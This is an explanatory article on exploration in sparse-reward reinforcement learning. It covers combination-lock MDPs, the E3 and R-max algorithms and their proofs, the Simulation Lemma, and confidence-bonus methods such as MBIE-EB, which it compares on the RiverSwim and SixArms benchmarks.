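# Exploration in sparse-reward reinforcement learning, from provably efficient tabular algorithms to deep intrinsic motivation

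## Why do sparse rewards make exploration hard?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns to act by trial and error. At each step the agent observes the state of its environment, picks an action, receives a numerical reward and moves to a new state. Its goal is to collect as much reward as it can. It learns only from the states its own actions have led to, not from a data set supplied in advance. It therefore has to divide its time between exploitation, which means using what it already knows to earn reward, and exploration, which means trying actions to learn what they do.

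Exploration is hardest when the reward is sparse, meaning it is zero except after long, specific sequences of actions. The agent must choose where to explore before it has received any reward. For game-playing agents, the standard example is the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge.

### States, policies and values

Most of the theory models the environment as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has S states, A actions, a probability P(s′ | s, a) of landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s, and a reward r(s, a). "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the current state and action. An MDP is tabular if it is small enough for every state-action pair to have its own entry in a table. The agent can then keep a visit count n(s, a), the number of times it has tried action a in state s.

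A policy π is a rule for choosing an action in each state. Its value is the total reward the agent can expect from following it:

V^π(s) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … | s₀ = s ]

The discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, makes later rewards count for less. Q^π(s, a) is the same expectation for an agent that takes action a first and follows π afterwards. The best achievable values, V∗ and Q∗, satisfy the Bellman equation:

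Q∗(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V∗(s′), where V∗(s) = maxₐ Q∗(s, a)

The sum is over all next states s′. An agent with a correct table of Q∗ values could act optimally just by taking the action with the highest value in each state.

The horizon is the number of steps over which reward counts. In episodic tasks it is a fixed number H, and the agent starts again after H steps. With discounting, later rewards count less, but there is no fixed cut-off. Kearns and Singh (2002), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, prove that rewards after step (1/(1−γ)) · log(Rmax/(ε(1−γ))) add at most ε to the value of any policy, where Rmax is the largest average reward in any state. For γ = 0.99, Rmax = 1 and ε = 0.1, this is about 690 steps. Theorists often drop the logarithm and treat 1/(1−γ), here 100, as the horizon.

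A model-based agent estimates P and r from experience and computes a policy from the estimates. A model-free agent skips the model and adjusts its values or its policy directly. The classic model-free method, Q-learning, changes one table entry after each step:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) ]

where α is a learning rate between 0 and 1. The update leaves open which action to take next. The usual choice is epsilon-greedy: take the action with the highest entry with probability 1 − ε, and otherwise pick one at random. (This ε is an exploration rate and has nothing to do with the accuracy ε above; the literature uses the letter for both.) Epsilon-greedy is a form of dithering, which means exploring by adding random actions to the current policy, with no plan to reach anything in particular.

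### A combination lock

A key-lock MDP might have 20 states in a row, with two actions in each. One action moves the agent to the next state, and the other sends it back to the start, ending the episode. Which action is which varies from state to state, and the agent does not know. The only reward is a 1 for the right action in state 20. Langford uses the term "key-lock MDP" in *Efficient Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*. Jin, Bubeck and colleagues (2018), in *Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?*, trace the construction back at least to Koenig and Simmons (1993), in *Complexity Analysis of Real-Time Reinforcement Learning*.

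Random play opens the lock with probability 2⁻²⁰, or about one episode in a million. Epsilon-greedy Q-learning does no better if its table starts at zero. Every reward before the first success is zero, so the table stays at zero and the agent chooses among tied actions at random. The first success changes only one entry, the one for the right action in state 20. To update the entry for state 19, the agent must reach state 20 from the start by chance again, which has probability 2⁻¹⁹ per episode. Updating state 18 then requires reaching state 19 by chance, with probability 2⁻¹⁸, and so on back along the chain, for a total of about two million episodes.

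The general results are also exponential. Langford gives a theorem that in some MDPs, an agent that explores at random with a fixed probability will, with probability at least one half, need on the order of A^S exploratory actions. Jin and colleagues use a variant in which only the actions in the first half of the episode must be right, and zero-initialised Q-learning still needs on the order of A^(H/2) episodes.

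Now suppose the agent records where each action led. In each episode, it follows the known path to the first untried action and tries it. The lock has only 20 × 2 = 40 state-action pairs, and the agent tries at least one new pair per episode, so 40 episodes are enough. In fact, it needs at most 21, because in the worst case it guesses wrong once in each of the 20 states and then opens the lock in the next episode. On average, it needs about 11.

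This calculation assumes the lock is deterministic, so trying an action once shows where it leads. If the same action can lead to different states, the agent has to repeat each action until its estimates are good enough. Much of the work in E3 and R-max, the best-known early algorithms with guarantees for general MDPs, is determining how many repeats that takes.

### What convergence proofs leave out

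Tabular Q-learning provably converges to Q∗ if the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often and the learning rate shrinks at a suitable pace. On the lock, epsilon-greedy with a fixed ε meets the first condition because every action always has a positive probability. The theorem applies, but the agent still receives zero reward for roughly its first million episodes.

Kearns and Singh complained that convergence results in the earlier literature require infinite exploration but specify no strategy for achieving it. Strehl, Li and Littman (2009), in *Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs*, add that such results do not guarantee any level of performance after a finite amount of experience. An algorithm that learns in 21 episodes and one that needs two million can converge to the same limit, so a proof of convergence does not show whether an algorithm explores efficiently.

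Theorists therefore use two finite-time measures. A PAC ("probably approximately correct") guarantee bounds how often the agent acts badly. Strehl and colleagues count the time steps at which the agent's current policy is worth less than V∗(s) − ε from the current state s. They call an algorithm PAC-MDP if, with probability at least 1 − δ, this count stays below a polynomial in S, A, 1/ε, 1/δ and 1/(1−γ). The bound does not restrict when these steps occur or how far the policy's value falls below V∗(s) − ε. Other papers use "PAC" for a bound on the samples an agent needs before it can output a near-optimal policy.

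Regret adds up the losses themselves. Over K episodes, with policy πₖ in episode k and start state s₁,

Regret(K) = Σₖ [ V∗(s₁) − V^πₖ(s₁) ]

On the lock, ignoring discounting, a random player loses almost 1 per episode, so its regret after K episodes is close to K. The agent with the notebook never accumulates more than 20 in regret. An agent that always falls short of optimal by slightly less than ε makes no mistakes on the PAC count, but its regret grows without limit. The two measures are still closely related. Jin and colleagues show that if regret grows more slowly than the number of steps, a policy drawn at random from those the agent has played is probably near-optimal after enough steps.

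### Why memory is not enough

Keeping a record of visits accounts for only part of the improvement. Suppose the agent keeps perfect visit counts and, in each state, takes whichever action it has tried less often there. Half of its visits to state 1 lead to state 2, half of those lead on to state 3, and only about one episode in half a million reaches state 20. The agent consults only the counts for its current state, so once it has tried both actions in state 1, it finds nothing there that favours either. The reason to prefer one is an untried action perhaps fifteen steps away, at the frontier, the boundary between the part of the environment the agent knows how to reach and the part it has not explored. To take that distant action into account, the agent has to plan a route to it.

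Osband, Van Roy and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions*, call this deep exploration, and their "deep-sea" example separates it from cheaper substitutes. The agent starts in the top left corner of an N × N grid and drops one row per step, moving left or right as it goes. As in the lock, which action means "right" differs from cell to cell. In the bottom right corner is a chest that holds, with equal odds, a treasure worth 1 or a bomb worth −1. Each move to the right along the diagonal costs 0.01/N. The costs are tiny, but they are enough to point a short-sighted agent the wrong way:

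| How the agent explores | Expected episodes to learn the best policy |
|---|---|
| Pure exploitation | infinite |
| Myopic: acts only for immediate reward or information | infinite |
| Dithering | order 2^N |
| Optimistic | order N |

The purely exploiting agent stays away because the chest is worth zero on average and reaching it incurs a penalty. The myopic agent learns which action means "right" in the first cell and then has no reason to take it. A dithering agent reaches the chest only by luck, which takes around 10¹⁵ episodes for N = 50.

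The optimistic agent assumes the chest holds treasure until it has seen otherwise, so it heads there whenever it knows the way. It follows the general principle of optimism, which is to act as if anything uncertain were as good as the data allow. The agent then either earns the reward it assumed was there or learns that it is not.

A common way to make an agent optimistic is to add an exploration bonus, also called an intrinsic reward, to the environment's reward. The agent gives itself this bonus for reaching something unfamiliar, and a typical bonus is proportional to 1/√n(s, a). The bonus must be included in the value function so that the Bellman equation can carry it backwards. An untried action in state 16 of the lock then raises the value of the right action in state 15, then in state 14, and eventually at the start. An agent that maximises this value walks to the frontier without needing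 a separate rule. If the bonus only breaks ties in the current state, the agent is still myopic.

### The first complexity results

Whitehead (1991) showed that undirected search can take exponentially long in tasks that give reward only on entering a goal state. In these tasks, a zero-initialised Q-learner follows a random walk until it first reaches the goal. Among the random actions that change the agent's distance to the goal, let p be the fraction that increase it. If p is above one half, the expected search time grows exponentially with the depth of the state space, with base p/(1−p). At p = 0.55, each extra level multiplies this time by about 1.22, and fifty levels multiply it by more than 20,000. At p = 0.5, the time grows only linearly with depth for a start at a fixed distance from the goal.

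So a sparse reward alone does not make dithering fail. If a wrong action in the lock moves the agent back one state instead of to the start, random play reaches the reward in 420 steps on average. Prompted by the success of deep agents with crude exploration, Liu and Brunskill (2018) derived sample bounds for Q-learning with random-walk exploration that depend on structural properties of the MDP. The lock's practical importance depends on how many real tasks resemble it, and Whitehead thought many did. A robot that fits engine parts together at random is much more likely to do something useless or harmful than to make progress, and the same seems true of most tasks whose steps must be done in order.

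Thrun (1992), in *Efficient Exploration In Reinforcement Learning*, distinguished undirected from directed exploration, and the field still uses this distinction. According to *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Gomrokchi and colleagues, 2021), undirected methods rely on randomness alone, while directed methods use knowledge about the learning process, such as visit counts, to steer the agent. Thrun and Moller objected that random actions waste time in regions the agent has already explored well. The lock is an extreme case, since three quarters of all random episodes end in the first two states.

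Koenig and Simmons then showed that, at least for reaching a goal in a deterministic environment, a very small change avoids the exponential number of steps. The agent receives a reward of −1 for every action, its value table starts at zero, and it always acts greedily. The value of each action it tries drops below zero while untried actions stay at zero, so the agent prefers what it has not tried. Repeated passes through familiar states lower the values there until the actions leading out have the highest values. In the worst case, the agent needs on the order of n³ steps for n states, with no random actions. Zero was a neutral starting value when the only reward was positive, but the penalty for each action made it optimistic. Their later article, *The Effect of Representation and Knowledge on Goal-Directed Exploration with Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms* (1996), proves that changing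 the initial values also makes the problem tractable.

A map helps further, but only in some environments. Koenig and Simmons (1993) prove in *Exploration with and without a Map* that every algorithm that starts with no knowledge of the environment needs on the order of n³ steps in some environment, whether or not it uses a map. In other environments, a map cuts the worst case from order n³ to order n². They also describe the behaviour that several researchers were then trying to approximate, in which the agent repeatedly goes to the closest state with an unexplored action and takes that action. The agent with the notebook does this on the lock.

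Early forms of intrinsic reward appeared in the same years. Richard Sutton's Dyna architecture, from 1990, learns a model of the environment and trains the agent on both simulated and real steps. The model becomes inaccurate when the environment changes, so Sutton added a bonus that grows with the time since the agent last tried an action. In a maze example from Tulane University lecture slides, a shortcut opened partway through, and the agent without the bonus never switched to it. Around the same time, Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed rewarding an agent for the errors of its own predictive model, as a form of artificial curiosity. Neither proposal bounded how long exploration would take. Kearns and Singh's E3 provided such a bound for general MDPs, with random transitions and no way to reset the agent to the start.

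## How do E3 and R-max guarantee near-optimal behaviour?

When transitions are random, an agent has to try each action repeatedly, and it needs a rule for when to stop. According to Strehl and colleagues, Fiechter (1994) was the first to prove a polynomial bound for such environments, but his agent could reset itself to a fixed start state. Kearns and Singh removed the need for resets with Explicit Explore or Exploit (E3), first published in 1998. Brafman and Tennenholtz (2002) then introduced R-max, a simpler algorithm with the same kind of guarantee.

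In both algorithms, the agent models the part of the environment it has sampled well and plans inside that model. The proofs show that each plan either earns close to the best possible reward or has a reasonable chance of taking the agent somewhere it has not sampled enough. The agent has a limited amount to sample, so it can only explore for a limited time.

### What "near-optimal" means

With discounting, an agent cannot make up for early losses. Kearns and Singh therefore require only that, after a polynomial number of steps, the agent stop in some state and output a policy whose value from that state is within ε of V∗. This is a weaker requirement than a high total reward.

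They also treat the case without discounting, where the agent maximises its average reward per step. Low early rewards then affect the average less and less, but this can take a long time. Suppose an environment has two states and one action. The first state gives no reward and leads to the second with probability 0.001 per step. The agent then stays in the second state, which gives a large reward at every step. Even an agent that knows all this waits a thousand steps on average for its first reward, so no learning algorithm can guarantee a good average much sooner.

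Kearns and Singh measure this delay by a policy's ε-return mixing time. This is the smallest T such that, from any start state, the policy's expected average reward over T or more steps is within ε of its long-run average. E3 nearly matches the best policy whose mixing time is at most T, in a number of steps polynomial in T. If a policy has a higher long-run average reward but a longer mixing time, the guarantee covers it only if T is raised. In the discounted case, T is the horizon.

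In *On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning*, Kakade (2003) later gave a guarantee that does not depend on mixing times. However long the agent runs, a modified R-max has near-optimal expected reward over the planning horizon on all but a polynomial number of steps. The PAC-MDP definition formalises this kind of guarantee.

### Known states

E3 starts with what Kearns and Singh call balanced wandering. In a new state, the agent takes an arbitrary action. In a state it has visited before, it takes the action it has tried least often there. It records the average reward in each state and how often each action led to each next state. After m visits, the state becomes known, and the agent no longer uses balanced wandering there.

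This rule failed on the 20-state lock when used on its own. E3 avoids the problem by using the rule only in unknown states and planning in known ones.

The threshold m has to be large enough for planning to be reliable. Kearns and Singh set it at

m = O( (S·T·Gmax/ε)⁴ · Varmax · log(1/δ) )

Here Gmax is the largest possible return over T steps, Varmax is the largest variance of the reward in any state, and δ is the probability of failure that the user will accept. Gmax is at most Rmax for average reward and T·Rmax for discounted reward.

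### The Simulation Lemma

The fourth power comes from the Simulation Lemma, which compares two MDPs with the same states and actions. If every transition probability and mean reward in one is within α of its counterpart in the other, and α is of order (ε/(S·T·Gmax))², then the T-step return of any policy in the comparison differs by at most ε between the two. An agent whose model is this close to the true MDP can therefore judge a policy by running it in the model.

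Small errors in the estimated transition probabilities compound over T steps. The proof first sets aside rare transitions, those with probability at most β. A walk of T steps crosses one of them with probability at most β·S·T, so they contribute at most β·S·T·Gmax to the return. For every other transition, an error of α is a relative error of less than α/β. The probability of a whole path is then off by a factor between (1 − α/β)^T and (1 + α/β)^T. Setting β = √α keeps both sources of error small, which is why the lemma has a square. Estimating a probability to within α takes on the order of 1/α² samples, so the square becomes a fourth power in the sample count.

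Brafman and Tennenholtz found a better argument for average reward with known rewards. They replace one MDP's transition probabilities with the other's, one time step at a time. If these probabilities differ by at most α, each replacement shifts the probabilities of all T-step paths by at most S·α in total, so T replacements shift them by at most S·T·α. Since no path has an average reward above Rmax, the expected average reward changes by at most S·T·α·Rmax. An accuracy of ε/(S·T·Rmax) is therefore enough, and this ratio doesn't need to be squared.

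Textbooks now usually state the lemma for discounted values. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, let ε_R be the largest error in the reward, and let ε_T be the largest total error in the next-state probabilities, summed over next states. Then

|V^π(s) − V̂^π(s)| ≤ ε_R/(1−γ) + γε_T/(2(1−γ)²)

where V̂ is the value in the model. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, show that this bound is very loose when γ is close to 1. With γ = 0.99, no reward error and ε_T = 0.05, it allows an error of 247.5, although no value can exceed 100. The standard proof adds a new ε_T of misplaced probability at every step, and the sum soon exceeds all the probability there is. Lobel and Parr instead track how far the two distributions over states still overlap after t steps, and obtain

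|V^π(s) − V̂^π(s)| ≤ 1/(1−γ) − (1−ε_R)/(1−γ(1−ε_T/2))

In the example, this gives about 71. They also construct a pair of MDPs that reaches the bound exactly, so it cannot be improved. For small errors, though, the older bound is the linear approximation of the new one, so the correction does little for E3, whose threshold already requires tiny errors.

### The Explore or Exploit Lemma

Let K be the set of known states. The known-state MDP, M_K, keeps the true rewards of these states and the true transitions between them. Every transition that leaves K goes instead to one extra state, s₀, which represents all unknown states. The reward there is zero, and the agent can never leave. The agent has only an estimate of M_K, but the Simulation Lemma guarantees that the estimate is good enough.

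M_K is a pessimistic model. Rewards are never negative, so a policy earns at least as much in the real environment as in M_K. The agent therefore cannot overestimate a plan inside the known region, but it can't tell from M_K alone whether a better plan exists outside that region.

The Explore or Exploit Lemma settles this. For any known start state and any α between 0 and 1, at least one of two things is true:

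- some policy in M_K has a T-step return within α of the best T-step return in the full environment, or
- some policy in M_K reaches s₀ within T steps with probability at least α/Gmax.

The proof takes only a few steps.

1. Let π be the best T-step policy in the full environment, with return U∗. If π earns at least U∗ − α in M_K, the first case holds. Suppose it earns less.
2. Split the T-step paths that π can take into those that stay inside K and those that leave it.
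3. A path that stays inside K has the same probability and the same return in both MDPs. Together, these paths contribute no more than π earns in M_K, which is less than U∗ − α.
4. The paths that leave K must therefore contribute more than α to U∗.
5. No path returns more than Gmax, so π leaves K with probability greater than α/Gmax. In M_K, leaving K means reaching s₀, and the second case holds.

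For average reward with Rmax = 1 and α = 0.05, the agent can either get within 0.05 of the optimum using what it knows, or find a plan that reaches an unknown state in at least one of every 20 attempts on average. The lemma also covers rewards that the agent has never seen, because if no plan can reach the unknown states with reasonable probability, their rewards can add little to any policy's return.

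### Two plans and a counting argument

E3 finds both kinds of policy by value iteration, a standard method that works backwards from the last step of the plan:

V_t(s) = r(s) + γ maxₐ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V_{t+1}(s′), starting from V_{T+1} = 0

The first run uses the estimated rewards, with zero for s₀, and produces the exploitation policy. The second run omits the discount and sets the reward to Rmax in s₀ and zero everywhere else. This produces the exploration policy, which leads the agent toward the frontier. Because the second run doesn't use the environment's rewards, it works equally well when the agent has never received any.

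With these parts in place, the algorithm is short:

1. In an unknown state, the agent does one step of balanced wandering.
2. In a known state, it computes both policies.
3. If the exploitation policy is within ε/2 of the optimal return, the agent stops and outputs it. For average reward, it follows the policy for T steps instead.
4. Otherwise, it follows the exploration policy for T steps. If either policy takes it into an unknown state, it goes back to step 1.

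The pigeonhole principle limits how much exploration is needed. Each state accounts for at most m steps of wandering before it becomes known, so at least one state must be known after S(m − 1) + 1 such steps, and all of them after S·m. By the lemma with α = ε/2, each exploration attempt produces at least one step of wandering with probability at least ε/(2Gmax). The agent therefore needs at most (2Gmax/ε)·S·m attempts on average, each lasting at most T steps. Increasing this number by a logarithmic factor gives a bound that holds with high probability. Once every state is known, the agent cannot reach s₀, so by the lemma it can only exploit.

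That is the worst case. The agent can stop as soon as it finds a good enough policy, and it may never visit some states.

Step 3 compares the exploitation policy with an optimal return that a real agent would not know. Kearns and Singh avoid this problem by having the agent first compute the probability that the exploration policy reaches s₀. If this is at least ε/(2Gmax), the agent explores. If not, the lemma guarantees that the exploitation policy is already good enough. The drawback is that the agent explores everything within reasonable reach before it exploits anything. If the mixing time is unknown, the agent runs the algorithm for T = 1, then T = 2, and so on, and the number of steps remains polynomial in the true mixing time.

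### R-max makes the choice implicit

R-max needs only one plan. The agent again adds a fictitious state to its model, but this one gives the maximum reward, Rmax, at every step forever. In the initial model, every action in every state gives Rmax and leads to the fictitious state. The agent computes the best T-step policy for this model and follows it. When it has tried an action in a state often enough, it replaces the fictitious transition with the observed frequencies and plans again.

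Strehl and colleagues give a discounted version that fits into one equation, where r̂ and P̂ are estimates from the agent's data:

Q(s, a) = r̂(s, a) + γ Σ P̂(s′ | s, a) maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) if n(s, a) ≥ m, and Rmax/(1−γ) otherwise

An action keeps its full optimistic value until its m-th trial and then loses it all at once, whereas an exploration bonus proportional to 1/√n would shrink gradually as the number of trials n grows. The estimates use only the first m trials, so the agent learns nothing from later ones.

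Brafman and Tennenholtz prove an implicit version of the Explore or Exploit Lemma. Let p be the probability that the R-max policy takes an unknown action within T steps in the real environment. Suppose for now that the known part of the model is exact.

1. Any policy earns at least as much in the optimistic model as in the real environment. The best policy for the model therefore has a return of at least U∗ in the model.
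2. The model and the environment differ only after an unknown action, and on any path the difference in average reward is at most Rmax. The policy's real return is therefore at least U∗ − p·Rmax.
3. If p is below α/Rmax, the policy is within α of optimal. Otherwise, it explores with probability at least α/Rmax.

The agent does not need to know which of these is happening. The Simulation Lemma bounds the effect of small errors in the known part, and the pigeonhole argument limits the number of exploratory runs as before.

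Brafman and Tennenholtz needed this change because they wanted an algorithm for two-player games in which one player's gain is the other's loss. The opponent can affect which states the agent reaches, so an agent that decides to explore may not succeed. If the opponent keeps an R-max agent away from unknown actions, the agent stays where its model is accurate and earns what it planned to earn. An MDP is the special case in which the opponent has only one action.

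R-max also gave a theoretical basis for optimistic starting values, which researchers had used for years. Sutton's bonus in Dyna and Schmidhuber's curiosity are related methods. Brafman and Tennenholtz point out that a well-known 1996 survey by Kaelbling, Littman and Moore listed optimism under "Ad-Hoc Techniques". The argument about known states does not require a reward. *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) includes a variant called ZeroRMax, which can produce a policy for any given reward function, though its sample complexity is "quite poor".

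### A four-state lock, by hand

Suppose a lock has four states and two actions, a and b, and the right combination is b, a, b, a. A wrong action ends the episode with no reward, and completing the combination gives a reward of 1. Transitions are deterministic, so one trial makes an action known. *Bridging RL Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (2023) gives a version of R-max for this case. It assigns an untried action a value of 1 for each remaining step, which is 4 in state 1 and 1 in state 4. If two actions have equal values, the agent takes a.

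The table shows the values of a and b in each state at the start of each episode.

| Episode | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 | Actions and result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4, 4 | 3, 3 | 2, 2 | 1, 1 | a: wrong |
| 2 | 0, 4 | 3, 3 | 2, 2 | 1, 1 | b, a, a: wrong in state 3 |
| 3 | 0, 3 | 2, 3 | 0, 2 | 1, 1 | b, b: wrong in state 2 |
| 4 | 0, 2 | 2, 0 | 0, 2 | 1, 1 | b, a, b, a: reward 1 |
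| 5 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 1 | b, a, b, a: reward 1 |

In episode 2, the agent finds that a is the correct action in state 2, yet in episode 3 it takes b there. Its estimated return is at most 2 for a, which leads to state 3, but still 3 for b, which it has not tried. Trying b uses up an episode, but otherwise the agent could not rule out a higher return from b.

By episode 5, the agent has tried seven of the eight state-action pairs. It never needs to try b in state 4, because b can give a reward of at most 1 and a already gives 1. The agent behaves optimally from then on, even though its model is incomplete. It took 10 steps to reach this point, within the deterministic-case theorem's bound of S × A × T, or 32. Kakade shows that no algorithm can improve on this kind of bound by more than a constant factor in every deterministic environment.

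With the same threshold and tie-breaking as R-max, E3 takes the same actions in the first four episodes. In episode 5, state 4 is still unknown because the agent has tried only one of its actions, so the agent goes there, tries b and loses the episode. E3 treats a state as known only after the agent has tried every action in it, whereas R-max can leave an action untried once its best possible value is no higher than one the agent can already get.

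### How many trials the proofs require

When transitions are random, Brafman and Tennenholtz set the number of trials for each action in each state at

max( (4·S·T·Rmax/ε)³, −6 ln³(δ/(6SA²)) ) + 1

A² is the number of pairs of actions by the two players. For a small environment with 10 states, T = 10, Rmax = 1 and ε = 0.1, the first term is 4,000³, or 6.4 × 10¹⁰. With two actions and δ = 0.05, the logarithmic term is about 3,700 and makes no difference. An MDP with these numbers has 20 state-action pairs, so the agent could need 1.28 × 10¹² trials, which would take about 15 days at a million steps per second. For E3, the factor (S·T·Gmax/ε)⁴ alone is 10¹² for average reward and 10¹⁶ for discounted reward.

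Much of this is slack in the proof. Brafman and Tennenholtz need each transition probability to be accurate to within ε/(2·S·T·Rmax), which here is 0.0005. They use a Chernoff bound, which limits the probability that an average strays far from its expected value. For convenience, they set the permitted error to K^(−1/3), where K is the number of trials. At 6.4 × 10¹⁰ trials, the chance of a bad estimate is below 2e⁻²⁰⁰⁰, but the proof requires only about 4 × 10⁻⁴. Fixing the error at 0.0005 and solving the same bound for K gives about 68 million trials, roughly a thousandth of the published figure.

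That is still a very large number for one action in a ten-state environment, mostly because the worst-case analysis allows for the errors across all 10 next states and all 10 time steps adding up in the same direction. Later analyses reduced the exponents in these bounds.

None of the authors presented their thresholds as practical settings. Kearns and Singh made "no serious attempt" to minimise their bounds and called them "far too large" to support claims of practical relevance. Brafman and Tennenholtz wrote that they had "little intuition" about how R-max would perform in practice, though they noted that an implementer has to choose only one of their bounds, the number of trials. In the version by Strehl and colleagues, the threshold m is an input, so a user can set it to 1, 5 or 50. The algorithm stays the same, but the theorem covers it only if m is as large as the proof requires.

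### What both proofs assume

A polynomial bound is useful only if the environment meets the conditions behind it. Both proofs rely on the following:

- The agent always recognises the state it is in. Its visit counts mean nothing if it mistakes one state for another or sees the same state as new each time.
- There are few enough states to visit each of them many times. The bounds are polynomial in S, but S grows exponentially with the number of variables that describe a state. Thirty yes-or-no variables already give more than a billion states.
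- The agent knows an upper bound on the reward. Brafman and Tennenholtz believe that it could start with a guess and raise it after meeting a reward that large, but they do not prove this, and they warn that too low a guess may not push the agent to explore enough. With sparse rewards, it could go a long time without any evidence that its guess is too low.
- The agent can plan exactly in its model. Value iteration takes on the order of S²·T operations for a fixed number of actions, and the agent has to repeat it as its model changes.
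- Transition probabilities and average rewards do not change over time. R-max relaxes this only to the extent of allowing an opponent whose actions the agent can observe.

The guarantees are also weaker if some mistakes are permanent. Brafman and Tennenholtz describe a state in which every action but one leads to a very low value. No algorithm can know the safe action in advance, so they consider their results mainly interesting for environments in which every state is reachable from every other. E3's discounted guarantee still applies to an agent stuck in a set of bad states, but the agent can satisfy it by outputting a policy that is near-optimal within those states.

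Kearns and Singh name two caveats in their introduction. They "assume that the agent can observe the state of the environment", which they concede may be impractical for some problems. They also do not address the possibility that "the state space may be so large" that a table is infeasible. The agent would then need function approximation, which replaces the table with a model, such as a neural network, that generalises from states it has seen to states it has not. Kearns and Koller (1999) extended E3 to state spaces with a known structure, but Kearns and Singh left the general case to future work.

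## How did later tabular algorithms need fewer samples?

The threshold m at which R-max switches from full optimism to none is hard to set. If m is too large, the agent keeps repeating actions that a few trials have already shown to be poor, but if it is too small, the agent may give up on a good action after a few unlucky trials. Later algorithms replaced this switch with an exploration bonus that shrinks a little after every trial, and theorists spent about fifteen years working out how few samples such an agent needs.

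### A bonus derived from a confidence interval

The idea comes from multi-armed bandits, problems with a single state in which the agent repeatedly chooses among slot-machine arms with unknown average payoffs. In interval estimation, the agent keeps a confidence interval for each arm's average payoff and pulls the arm with the highest upper bound. That arm is either good or poorly known. If it is not good, more pulls narrow its interval until another arm has a higher upper bound.

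Strehl and Littman (2008), in *An analysis of model-based Interval Estimation for Markov Decision Processes*, carried this over to MDPs in two versions. Model-based Interval Estimation (MBIE) puts an interval around each average reward and a region around each next-state distribution, then plans in the most favourable MDP that fits inside them. MBIE-EB, where EB stands for exploration bonus, is simpler. The agent plans in its estimated model and adds a bonus to each action:

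Q̃(s, a) = r̂(s, a) + γ Σ P̂(s′ | s, a) maxₐ′ Q̃(s′, a′) + β/√n(s, a)

Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and an untried action gets the highest possible value, 1/(1−γ). The constant β must be large enough that Q̃ almost never falls below the true optimal value Q∗. Strehl and Littman find β as follows.

1. Take the first k trials of action a in state s. For trial i, let Xᵢ = rᵢ + γV∗(sᵢ), the reward plus the discounted optimal value of the state that followed. The agent doesn't know V∗, but the proof can still use it. By the Bellman equation, Xᵢ has mean Q∗(s, a), and it always lies between 0 and 1/(1−γ).
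2. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the average of such samples strays from its mean. The probability that the average falls short of Q∗(s, a) by β/√k or more is at most exp(−2β²(1−γ)²). The number of trials has cancelled out. A bonus that shrinks as 1/√k therefore gives the same protection at every count.
3. The agent ignores data after the m-th trial of each action, so there are at most S·A·m averages that could go wrong. Setting β = (1/(1−γ)) · √(ln(2SAm/δ)/2) makes the probability of each failure at most δ/(2SAm), and the probability of any failure at most δ/2.
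4. Value iteration starts at 1/(1−γ), which is at least Q∗ everywhere. Suppose the values are still optimistic after some number of iterations. The next value of (s, a) is then at least r̂ + γ Σ P̂·V∗ + β/√n, which is the average of the Xᵢ plus the bonus. By step 2, that is at least Q∗(s, a), so the values remain optimistic.

Hoeffding's inequality assumes independent samples, but an agent's samples are not quite independent, because the outcomes of earlier trials can affect whether the agent ever returns to state s. Strehl and Littman show that the bound still holds.

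The bonus contains no factor of S outside the logarithm because its derivation only compares the estimated and true averages of one fixed function, V∗, which doesn't require all S next-state probabilities to be accurate. Other parts of the proof do require that, and the final PAC bound for MBIE-EB is no better than the one for R-max. Interval estimation saves samples in easier problems. In a bandit, R-max pulls every arm m times, while interval estimation stops pulling an arm as soon as the top of its interval falls below the top of another arm's.

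### RiverSwim and SixArms

Strehl and Littman tested the difference on two small environments. RiverSwim has six states in a row. Swimming left always works and earns 5 at the left end. Swimming right moves the agent forward 30% of the time and sometimes carries it back, but the right end gives a reward of 10,000. In SixArms, the agent starts in a central state with six arms. A successful pull moves it to a room where the right action earns a reward at every step. The easiest arm always succeeds and leads to rewards of 50. The hardest succeeds 1% of the time and leads to rewards of 6,000.

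In *The many faces of optimism*, Szita and Lőrincz (2008) collected scores for these algorithms and added scores for their own algorithm, the optimistic initial model (OIM). The table gives total reward over 5,000 steps, in millions, averaged over 1,000 runs with 95% confidence intervals. The experimenters tuned every algorithm for each environment.

| Algorithm | RiverSwim | SixArms |
|---|---|---|
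| E3 | 3.02 ± 0.03 | 1.62 ± 0.24 |
| R-max | 3.01 ± 0.04 | 2.82 ± 0.26 |
| MBIE | 3.17 ± 0.02 | 9.21 ± 0.56 |
| MBIE-EB | 3.09 ± 0.02 | 9.49 ± 0.59 |
| OIM | 3.20 ± 0.02 | 10.01 ± 0.65 |

On RiverSwim, the best and worst scores differ by about 6%. On SixArms, both versions of MBIE earn more than three times as much as R-max. Strehl and Littman found that R-max did best there with a threshold of m = 6. There is a 94% chance that six pulls of the hardest arm all fail, in which case R-max permanently stops pulling that arm. A larger m would avoid this, but would also require extra pulls of every poor arm. None of the algorithms did well in absolute terms. An agent that knew which arm to pull would need about 100 pulls to get into the best room and would earn roughly 29 million.

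Dithering did much worse on tasks like these. Szita and Lőrincz also used a 50 × 50 maze with a reward of 1,000 in the far corner and decoy rewards of 500 in two other corners. Epsilon-greedy with ε = 0.2 never found the goal in 20 runs, while OIM and an earlier form of MBIE found it in all 20.

The tuned constants were far from the theoretical ones. For RiverSwim with γ = 0.95, δ = 0.05 and m as low as 1,000, the formula for β gives about 51, but the best value in the experiments was 0.4. The agents that did well therefore used a bonus of the same form, but the theoretical guarantee did not apply to them.

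### Bonuses that shrink too fast

OIM uses a bonus that shrinks faster. Its model starts with one imaginary transition from every state-action pair to a paradise state. Each real trial reduces the weight of this transition, so the resulting bonus falls roughly as 1/n. *Near-Bayesian Exploration in Polynomial Time* (Kolter and Ng, 2009) studied a similar bonus, β/(1 + n), and compared it with MBIE-EB on a five-state chain. With the best constant for each, the β/(1 + n) bonus earned more reward.

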